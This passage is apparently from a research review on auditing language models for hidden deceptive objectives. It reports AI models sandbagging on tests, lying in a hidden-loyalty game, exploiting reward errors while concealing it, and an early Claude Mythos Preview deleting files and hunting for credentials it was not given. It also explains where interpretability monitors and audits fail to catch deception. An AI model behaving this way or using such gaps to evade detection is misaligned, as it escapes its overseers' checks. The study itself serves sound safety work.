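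In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overall counts probably overstate how often mechanisms differ, because any shortfall larger than sampling noise counted as a failure and each circuit kept only the top 5 per cent of connections, but these choices are less likely to explain a drop this large.

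Pooling different kinds of prompt can hide that a model uses a different mechanism for each. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mixture of additions and box questions. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit for additions alone scored −0.17 on box questions, and the circuit for box questions alone scored 0.12 on additions. The pooled circuit had combined connections from both. An auditor who pools dialogues and coding sessions could likewise report one mechanism for deception when the model has two, so auditors should report results separately for each kind of input. Rai and colleagues also propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits, though they treat the groups only as hypotheses about mechanisms.

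A component can pass several tests on one kind of prompt without carrying a computation that works on others. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied an attention head (one of the individual units of a layer's attention) that helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with clock-time arithmetic. Restoring the head's activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. Copying from a prompt that required the same computation as the subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context from the prompt rather than the operation "add".

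In about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, no head that Quirke tested transferred cleanly. This is limited evidence against portable mechanisms, because the closest positive control succeeded in only one of three small networks trained for the purpose.

Steering directions have similar problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier findings that steering can work on average while pushing some answers the wrong way, and that it often works less well when the prompt changes. In Braun's own experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat, which used 36 sets of two-choice questions, steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of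 Language Models* (2026) finds that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability in several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

An auditor can compute these measures from activations they already have. Poor separation is a good reason to expect problems, but good separation in the audit data is weaker evidence about deployment, because deployment inputs may separate differently.

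### Conditions for carrying a causal result over

Doctors have a similar problem when they apply a drug trial to patients unlike those who took part. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. Researchers represent what they know about the two populations in a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks where the populations may differ. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) formally defines an effect as transportable if experiments and observations from the old population, together with observations from the new one, determine a unique value for it in every model that fits the diagram.

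In the simplest case, the populations differ only in their mix of cases, such as the ages of patients. The researcher can then reweight:

effect in new population = Σ (effect among cases of kind z) × (share of kind z in new population)

Suppose resetting the layer-30 direction removes 90 per cent of lies in short dialogues and 50 per cent in coding sessions. If 80 per cent of the audit's lies come from dialogues and the rest from coding sessions, the overall figure is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent. If 80 per cent of the lies in deployment come from coding sessions instead, the overall figure falls to 58 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

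Reweighting can also introduce an error. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* gives another example, in which two populations have the same age distribution and differ only in how age relates to a measured stand-in for it. The effect then carries over unchanged, and reweighting by the stand-in would distort it. For an auditor, prompt length might be such a stand-in. If deployment prompts are longer only because the company's software adds a standard footer, reweighting the results by length would correct for a difference that doesn't matter.

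*Variable selection for transportability* (2019) sets out two conditions for reweighting. The chosen variables must account for every difference between the populations that matters to the effect (s-admissibility), and every kind of case in the new population could have appeared in the old one (overlap). For an audit, the network must also be the same in both settings, and the auditor must know the mix of inputs in deployment.

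| Condition | What can break it | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | Later training | Whether the weights have changed; if so, repeat the tests |
| Overlap | A trigger that nobody sampled; evaluation awareness | Whether the audit included each kind of input that appears in deployment logs, for kinds the auditor can name |
| Same effect within each kind | Mechanism switching | Whether the effect holds in subgroups and on logged deployment inputs |
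| Known mix | A change in how people use the model | Recent logs, but not future use |

An auditor with permission to use deployment logs can rerun the logged prompts with an intervention. This also helps with evaluation awareness if the auditor reproduces the whole input exactly, including any tool results, because then nothing in the input can reveal that the run is a test. But replay can't help with inputs that nobody has logged, and the auditor can't confirm overlap for a trigger they haven't thought of.

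Joshi and colleagues argue that when edits to a model fail on new prompts, the cause is an unexamined assumption about transportability. They leave open whether transportability criteria can predict where an edit will work before it is made. Auditors can use the theory to identify which assumptions to check, but nobody has yet shown that it can forecast failures in language models.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

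An auditor who samples from the right population still sees only part of it. Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) is a procedure for reporting how much uncertainty remains, which Asiaee (2026) applies to measures such as IIA and patching effects.

1. State the input distribution D and the intervention distribution Π. For the layer-30 claim, D could be a random draw from the model's lies about deleted files. Π could be a random choice of the honest run that supplies the new value along the direction.
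2. Define a score Y between 0 and 1 for each test. Here Y is 1 if the lie survives the reset and 0 if the model answers honestly. For a graded effect, Y can be the share of the gap between two runs that a patch closes, with values outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end.
3. Define the target as θ = E[Y], the average score over D and Π. In this example, θ is the failure rate.
4. Run the tests and report an interval for θ, using a method that suits how the auditor decides when to stop.

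An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval assumes that the auditor fixed the number of tests in advance. If they check after every test and stop when the result looks good, they have many chances to stop on a result that looks good only by luck. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of tests, with a 95 per cent probability that every interval in the series contains θ. The auditor can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

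The simplest version spreads the permitted error δ, here 0.05, over all possible numbers of tests n. Each n gets δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. After n tests the interval extends on either side of the average score by

b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n)

A second version is usually much narrower. It works like a gambler betting against each candidate value of θ at odds that would be fair if that value were true. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 when betting against the true value. The auditor can therefore rule out every value against which the stake has grown 20-fold. In Asiaee's experiments, this version reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

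CIF also lets auditors concentrate on interventions that they expect to fail. They draw from a mixture of the original distribution and a proposal q̃ that can change as results come in:

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃

Each score then gets the weight Π/q, so an intervention drawn five times as often as it would be under Π counts one-fifth as much. Without the weights, the average would reflect the auditor's search distribution q instead of the stated distribution Π. Auditors can choose interventions this way, but the inputs must still be independent draws from D, so auditors who rewrite prompts to provoke failures should report those tests separately.

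Changing Π can change the conclusion. Asiaee tested reduced versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and each test replaced some of those units' values with values from another image. The version that kept the units with the most varied activations agreed with the full network 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of having its value replaced, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent.

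A certificate also doesn't show that the explanation is right. In the 10 per cent condition, even a version that kept 256 randomly chosen units received a certificate of at least 90 per cent agreement. Asiaee acknowledges that CIF addresses estimation but not whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure. An auditor still needs to test random directions and run the checks for hidden pathways.

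### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the auditor fixes the number of tests at 3,000, draws 3,000 independent lies from D, and finds that the reset removes every one. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

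An auditor who monitors the results while deciding when to stop needs a confidence sequence. For the same record of no failures, the betting version gives an upper bound of about 0.2 per cent and the simpler version about 5.8 per cent.

All these bounds apply only to the tested distribution. Suppose 1 per cent of the lies in deployment are of a kind that the audit never sampled, such as lies in sessions lasting several days. The tests are silent on these, so in the worst case the reset fails on all of them:

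0.99 × 0.1 per cent + 0.01 × 100 per cent ≈ 1.1 per cent

Another 27,000 tests of the original kind without a failure would lower the overall bound only to about 1.01 per cent. But 300 tests of the missing kind without a failure would lower it to about 0.13 per cent. This figure assumes that the auditor calculates each of the two bounds at 97.5 per cent confidence, so that both hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. The auditor must also know that the missing kind exists and how common it is. For an unknown trigger, the 1 per cent share is an assumption, and the safety case should present it as one.

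The tests must also be independent. If the auditor generated the 3,000 cases from 30 randomly chosen templates, and all cases from the same template behave alike, the auditor has effectively run 30 tests and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

A mostly honest model is unlikely to produce 3,000 lies for the auditor to test. With 60 lies and no failures, the bound is 4.9 per cent. The auditor could reach 3,000 test cases more easily by including honest runs and counting a failure only when the model lies while the direction is inactive. But if the model never lied during those tests, any direction would pass, including a random one.

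### Small changes of wording

CIF estimates an average, and an average can be reassuring even if a slight rewording defeats the method. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study worst cases instead. They tested interpretable replacement networks, which stand in for part of a model and represent its activity as a short list of labelled features. Some were sparse autoencoders and others were transcoders, which imitate the output of an MLP.

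One study took five families of small open models and compared their 20 most active features before and after attacks that paraphrased a sentence. It measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. When the attack could replace one word with a synonym, overlap at the layer where it was lowest ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. An overlap of 0.27 means the lists share 8 or 9 of their 20 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range was 0.05 to 0.38.

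The leading example is a request for help to "culture a sample" using laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features concerned biology, and an attack removed all four, so an auditor who relied on these features might have approved the request. The example is less alarming than it looks because the attack searched a continuous region built from the activations of sentences with synonyms, and the activation it found may not correspond to any real sentence. Some change in the features is also legitimate, because the model may process the new wording differently. For example, GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21 per cent of the one-word paraphrases.

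To obtain a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff define a replacement network as δ-equivalent to the model if its error stays within δ for every activation in such a region. For a sparse autoencoder, the condition is

‖H − SAE(H)‖∞ ≤ δ for every H in the region

where H is an activation, SAE(H) is its reconstruction, and the double bars with ∞ denote the largest error in any single number. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and that of the MLP. A verifier calculates a set that must contain every possible error, which gives an upper bound on the smallest valid δ. An attack that looks for large errors gives a lower bound.

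In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the verifier's conservatism does not fully explain the poor results there. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder to keep errors small across whole regions. This reduced the certified bound by about 90 per cent, but they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. The true number may be higher, because the proof assumes that all competing features can reach their maximum at once, which may be impossible for a single activation.

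An auditor can thus certify that one replacement network stays close to one layer of a model for small changes around a given sentence. Certifying a whole model would require linking the guarantees from layer to layer, and the certified regions are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Even a faithful replacement network may lack a feature for the behaviour that matters. A certificate for synonyms of one sentence also does not rule out a trigger in a different kind of conversation.

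### Whether internals generalise better than behaviour

The usual argument for auditing a mechanism is that it should explain new inputs, while behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone tried. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for part of this argument in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used DAS to locate the variables that Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses in five tasks. They then changed the prompts, for instance by translating names or adding typing errors, and predicted which of the model's answers would be correct.

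Counterfactual simulation takes a variable's value from a new prompt and inserts it into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs match what the algorithm predicts for that value, the model has probably computed the variable properly. This method gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 changed settings. In a task where the model works out which of two people received an object, its AUROC was 0.997 after the language of the names changed, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence.

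The advantage was smaller where researchers know only part of the mechanism. On a multiple-choice exam with distracting text, it was 0.810 to 0.770, and on unchanged prompts the confidence score did slightly better. All the changes left the task the same. The comparison was with confidence scores and classifiers trained on other activations, so it doesn't show that an internal audit predicts deployment better than a broad set of behavioural tests.

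These results are compatible with the circuits that failed to transfer, because Huang and colleagues checked whether the model was still using the mechanism on each new input rather than assuming it would carry over. Checking each input is a more realistic goal for an auditor than making a claim about all future inputs, but it requires extra tests during deployment.

A model could deceive without using the deception direction an auditor has identified, so finding that direction inactive doesn't rule out deception. The auditor can also check whether a known mechanism for answering correctly is present. If it is missing, the auditor has a reason to investigate without needing to know how the model would lie. Suppose a user asks whether the model deleted a file. An honest algorithm reads the log, stores whether a deletion occurred, and reports it. If the model stored "deleted" but answered "no",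 inserting that stored value into honest runs should produce "yes", and the auditor could flag the original answer because it differs. Nobody appears to have tested this method on deception, and it requires a question for which the auditor can write down the honest algorithm and locate its variables in the model.

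## Trying the audit methods on models with known hidden behaviour

Auditors may question a model, steer it and read its activations, and find no deceptive objective. This result is reassuring only if the same methods usually find such an objective when there is one. To learn how often they do, auditors need to try the methods on models whose hidden behaviour is already known.

### What a clean audit is worth

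Two rates determine how far a clean audit should change anyone's mind. The detection rate d is the share of models with a hidden objective that the audit flags. The false-alarm rate f is the share of models without one that it flags anyway. If p is the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean result:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

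If p is 5 per cent, d is 60 per cent and f is 10 per cent (invented values), then 50 of 1,000 such models have a hidden objective. The audit flags 30 of these and clears 20. It also clears 855 of the other 950, so 20 of the 875 cleared models have a hidden objective. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5 per cent to about 2.3 per cent.

If the detection rate is only 20 per cent, the audit clears 40 of the 50, and the probability after a clean result is 40/895, or about 4.5 per cent, only slightly below the 5 per cent without an audit. If the detection rate is 10 per cent, equal to the false-alarm rate, a clean result leaves the probability at 5 per cent.

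Repeating the audit may not help. The detection rate may be 60 per cent because the method always finds some kinds of objective and never finds others. In that case, a second audit would miss the same 20 models, and a second clean result would not lower the probability any further. If instead the second audit's misses were independent of the first's, two clean results would lower the probability to about 1 per cent.

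### Audits with a known answer

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known unwanted behaviour. Liu and Chen used planted pathways to check whether an intervention worked through the right mechanism, and researchers can use a model organism to check a whole audit in a similar way.

Auditing such models for a hidden objective goes back to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. That is a detection rate of 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 19 to 99 per cent even if we treat the teams as independent.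 The rate also applies to only one objective in one model. Since no team received a model without a hidden objective, the exercise could not measure a false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models alongside models that sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities during tests. A red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent, although two of these had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models and classified one of the five correctly. It flagged all three innocent models, including a small public model padded with layers that did nothing. The only model it cleared, and recommended for deployment, was a sandbagger called Cedar.

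The blue team had trained classifiers to detect deception from the activations, and these were right about Cedar. But double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not trust them. In a second round the team could also train the models, and training on a single worked example brought out Cedar's hidden ability, which raised the score to two out of five.

The team did not intervene on activations during the game. Afterwards, knowing the answers, the researchers added noise to the activations to see whether performance would rise. They judged that with great effort this method might have done almost as well as training, though with false alarms. Success after the answers are known is weak evidence that the method would have worked during the game. Taylor and colleagues also decline to estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice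 game.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which they could run thousands of times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

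The researchers made four models for each of 14 behaviours, 56 in all. They instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as behaving this way. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by combining this with a penalty for confessing.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After investigating, it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

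Five of the tools were white-box, meaning that they used the model's internals. Three of these only read activations:

- sparse autoencoder features, with labels
- the logit lens, which shows what words a middle layer's activations would produce if they went straight to the output
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words

The other two were interventions. Each added a direction at layer 40 and showed the agent the steered reply next to the ordinary one. One direction came from the difference between an honest and a deceptive answer, and the other from the difference between replies that open with a confession and replies that open blandly.

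The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target's internals. It had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, from many varied openings supplied by a second model. Two other black-box tools that used a second model in the same way reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent. But activation oracles and steering towards confession were the most useful white-box tools, each beating conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little. Whether a tool intervened on the model or only read from it was therefore a poor guide to whether it helped.

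The honesty result is a practical example of mistaking what a model can be steered to do for what it ordinarily does. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agent then investigated. An auditor can still use a steered confession as a lead if they then look for the behaviour in unsteered runs.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent had a white-box tool in addition to conversation.

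| Behaviour instilled through | Imitating evasive answers | Also penalising confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group (top left) and 22.2 per cent on the hardest (bottom right). No tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group. An auditor who had validated a white-box tool only on the easiest group would have expected it to help on the hardest, where it slightly lowered the success rate.

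These success rates cannot be used directly in the formula for a clean audit. Every target had a planted behaviour, the agent knew it was looking for one, and it had to submit ten guesses even if it had found nothing. Because it could not report a clean result, there is no false-alarm rate. A real auditor who made ten accusations about every model would detect many hidden behaviours but would be little help in telling which models had them.

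### Good evidence in the wrong hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have used the raw text completion tool, it never did. This is why the versions in which a second model wrote the openings did so much better.

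Tools also distracted the agent. One tool gave it summaries of conversations from an existing automated audit. In runs where the agent read these summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with conversation alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised without them.

The agent also sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to this behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

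The one striking success for a read-only tool came from sparse autoencoder features. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, conversation alone found the behaviour in 1 run out of 16, and these features raised this to 8. But activation oracles found it in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools each found it in 15. The model was also one of the twelve that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, so the result is less independent than it appears.

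A detection rate depends on the whole audit procedure, including the auditor. If a safety case cites how often a steering tool surfaces evidence, it should also report how often auditors using that tool reached the right answer. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, or a patient human, might close much of the gap between the two rates.

### Deception features that missed the lies

One shortcut is to check whether features already labelled "deception" are active. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tried this on models that were lying. The models played a game of hidden loyalties adapted from the board game *Secret Hitler*. The model is the secret leader of one party, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer will probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

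They first read the activations of Google's Gemma 2 with a public set of sparse autoencoders, whose features a language model had labelled. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only one relevant feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

They then intervened on more than 100 features with labels related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, turning them down to the minimum or up to the maximum. The model still lied about its side. Turning down a feature for bananas with the same procedure did stop the model from mentioning bananas. This positive control shows that the intervention could remove at least a topic.

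An auditor who took inactive deception features as a sign of honesty would have cleared a model while it was lying. The steering failure is weaker evidence, because other features may carry the same information. The samples were small, from 2 to 30 games per model, and the main prompt told the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. Smith and colleagues' worry about role-play applies here, because features that respond to real attempts to mislead might well stay inactive during a bluff in a game.

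In another task, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They ignored the labels and looked at overall patterns of feature activity, which separated the cases where the model traded from those where it refused. They take this to suggest that the activations contain useful information that the labels miss. But the features that differed most concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, so the patterns may reflect talk of trading rather than deceit.

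### Whether planted behaviour resembles the natural kind

All these detection rates come from behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into the models, usually by training them briefly on little else. Such training may leave traces that a natural objective would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the models they came from. The differences reflected the subject of the training even on unrelated text. An AI agent given the results of steering the model with these differences, or of decoding them into words, could identify the training objective far better than by prompting alone. The researchers think narrow training makes these traces stronger than ordinary training on varied data would.

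Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters for detection. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven methods to instil each quirk, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how strongly the models showed a quirk therefore do not fully explain the differences in detection.

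Detection varied widely with how the model had acquired the quirk. One training method tried to imitate natural development by altering the data in a stage of the model's original training, so that the model learned the quirk alongside everything else. For both activation oracles and steering, this method gave the lowest or second-lowest detection for essentially every quirk. Detection also fell when a new model learned the quirk by imitating the ordinary answers of a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of cases in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in the imitators. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference.

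Most of the better results also depended on comparing the model with a version from before it had the quirk. An outside auditor may not have such a version, and if an objective formed gradually, it is unclear which earlier version would count as free of it.

Detection rates are not necessarily lower on real targets than on model organisms, because the training that creates an organism may also make it less realistic and harder to read. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training can damage a model, so that it repeats itself or gives no reasons for its answers. They propose checking that an organism keeps the original model's knowledge, chat quality, style of reasoning and ordinary activations. When they checked 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on the less damaged ones. The rank correlation between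 its performance and the models' scores on a general knowledge test was 0.76.

They then trained 163 models to have a bias in medical reasoning based on the patient's gender, age or race. Among the models with a racial bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among those with a gender bias, the ones that kept more of their chat quality revealed less. Steering towards honesty helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, as did two read-only tools, but it lowered the auditor's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

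These are correlations, and Wang, Bau and Wallace describe their criteria as proxies for realism. I would add that the original model never had the behaviour, so resembling it shows that training did little damage, but not that the model stores its bias as it would store one from ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues come closer to answering that question by imitating how a behaviour might arise, but only in models with about a billion parameters and with quirks the models had no reason to hide.

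### Choosing a detection rate for the real target

The formula requires the detection rate on the model under audit, for the kind of objective it might really have, but model organisms give detection rates on other models. Applying one of those rates to the audited model requires the same sort of argument as applying a causal effect to a new population. Here the populations may differ in how the behaviour arose, which affects detection.

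A developer can avoid some of the difference by using several methods to plant behaviours in copies of the model it intends to release. It can also include untouched copies and copies with harmless oddities to measure false alarms. The auditors should not know which copies are which. If detection varies with the training method, as it did in AuditBench, the developer should report the detection rate for each method as well as the average.

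Suppose that AuditBench's success rates on its easiest and hardest groups were true detection rates, and that the false-alarm rate was 10 per cent. A clean audit would then lower a 5 per cent prior to 2.8 per cent at the easy rate and 4.4 per cent at the hard one. An auditor who cannot choose between two detection rates can average them. If 60 and 20 per cent seem equally likely, the average is 40 per cent, and a clean audit would lower the same prior to about 3.4 per cent.

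For a single clean audit to lower a 5 per cent prior to 1 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, the detection rate on the real target would have to be about 83 per cent. A developer who claims such a reduction needs evidence that a deceptive objective from ordinary training would be at least as easy to find as the planted ones. To measure this directly, researchers would need a set of models known to have acquired deceptive objectives through ordinary training, and none of these studies had one.

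## What interventions showed in published audits of frontier models

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though they have not studied a deceptive objective that arose in ordinary training. They publish some of their evidence in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, safety tests and behaviour in trial use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has included interventions in several system cards. Most of these interventions concern either evaluation awareness or the model's internal state when it does something its users did not want.

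### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often wrote during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the results would poorly predict its behaviour in use. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2025) describes how researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness and repeated the tests.

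They first looked for directions that might represent this awareness. Using a sparse autoencoder, they compared the final model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, the features whose activity had grown most included some for fake or fictional content. The researchers chose ten features and four differences in activations between prompts, such as the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". They then ran the model while subtracting one of these 14 directions at every token.

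The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model works as an agent and could misbehave for its own benefit. Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention testing less often, and subtracting some of them also made it misbehave. Two other sets of scenarios gave weaker results.

| Scenarios | Unsteered replies that mention testing | Misaligned without steering | Misaligned with a direction subtracted |
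|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting ten random features of the same size never produced misbehaviour on the honeypots, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. This control matches only the ten features, because the researchers did not scale the four prompt differences to the same size. The highest rate is also unlikely to be a chance result of testing 14 directions. If every direction had a true rate of 1 per cent, the chance of any reaching 8 in 100 would be about 1 in 9,000. The sabotage result is much less secure, since it rests on one or a few misaligned runs out of 50. If three runs out of 100 misbehave, chance alone would put all three in the same group of 50 about a quarter of the time.

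Anthropic infers that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model has also improved in other ways. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios, and attempts to suppress evaluation awareness never made the final version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehave that often. This comparison assumes that suppression removed most of the awareness. The researchers could observe only that the model mentioned testing less often, and a model may stop mentioning a test that it still recognises.

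The misbehaviour may have other explanations. A direction might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses such choices when it misbehaves. The experiment therefore supports the capacity claim that subtracting some of these directions can make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in up to 9 per cent of honeypots of this kind. This result may not generalise far, because the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training.

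To find out whether the features affected behaviour in ordinary runs, Anthropic examined 1,000 unsteered responses, ten for each honeypot. These came from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned testing too often to leave enough responses for comparison. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activity of four of the features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. This was true even when the researchers used only activations from the prompt. The features may therefore have slightly influenced ordinary behaviour. But the evidence is weak, because an artificial-looking prompt could activate them and also encourage good behaviour by another route.

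These interventions did not reveal a deceptive objective. When suppression did make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, it most often did so by complying with harmful instructions or going along with a leading scenario, rather than by pursuing misaligned goals of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. That would be less sinister, but the model could still behave worse in deployment without that reminder.

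The effect also seems to depend on training. For Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, Anthropic stopped training on honeypot-like scenarios. Similar steering still reduced that model's remarks about testing but had little effect on misbehaviour.

### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

The most extensive set of interventions is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In trial use, early versions of the model sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete. The researchers wanted to know which internal states made such actions more likely.

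The researchers took records of real coding sessions inside the company in which the model had done something destructive. They cut off each record just before the destructive action, then steered the model as it continued from that point. The steering directions included sparse autoencoder features, emotion vectors and persona vectors. Emotion vectors come from activations on stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, and persona vectors come from activations on prompts that ask the model to adopt different personalities.

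Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" persona had the opposite effects. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while the others make it stop and consider the risks. The company compares this to how people in a bad mood tend to ruminate.

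The researchers then looked for the same pattern without steering. They compared activations just before destructive actions with activations at similar points in sessions where the model had paused to think and done no harm. Positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive actions, and negative emotion and careful persona vectors were less active. This check is useful because steering could have worked through a pathway the model does not normally use.

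The match does not establish that the model ordinarily acts destructively through these directions. All the harmless responses in the comparison began with deliberation, and the steering had already shown that the directions affect deliberation. The difference in activations may therefore indicate only that the model was about to deliberate. Applying the reset described earlier for recorded lies to destructive runs would be a closer test.

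Steering probably didn't work just by disturbing the model, because different emotions had opposite effects. But the three groups of directions stood out from a large panel because their effects were reliable, so new sessions would give a fairer estimate of the size of those effects. The researchers also chose sessions that had ended in a destructive action, so the experiment can't show how often the model behaves this way in general. It supports the claim that, in an early version of Mythos Preview, these directions could raise or lower the rate of destructive actions in sessions of this kind, and that unsteered activations varied in the same way.

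### A feature that prevents an action when turned up or down

In another session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and began searching for ones it had not been given. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. If this feature drove the search, subtracting it should stop the model from searching, and adding it should make the model more likely to search.

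Subtracting the feature stopped the search, and the model went on with the task by ordinary means without considering it. But adding the feature also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. The refusals began at strengths well below those that make the model incoherent. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of such a feature made the unwanted action more common, and adding more led to refusals.

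Anthropic proposes that these features have two roles. They bring the unwanted action to mind, and they also carry a negative connotation that can trigger a refusal when the feature is strong enough. A simple model shows how this could produce such results:

share of runs with the action = share that consider it × (1 − share of those that refuse)

With invented numbers, it gives the following.

| Steering | Considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Takes the action |
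|---|---|---|---|
| Feature subtracted | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 60% | 10% | 54% |
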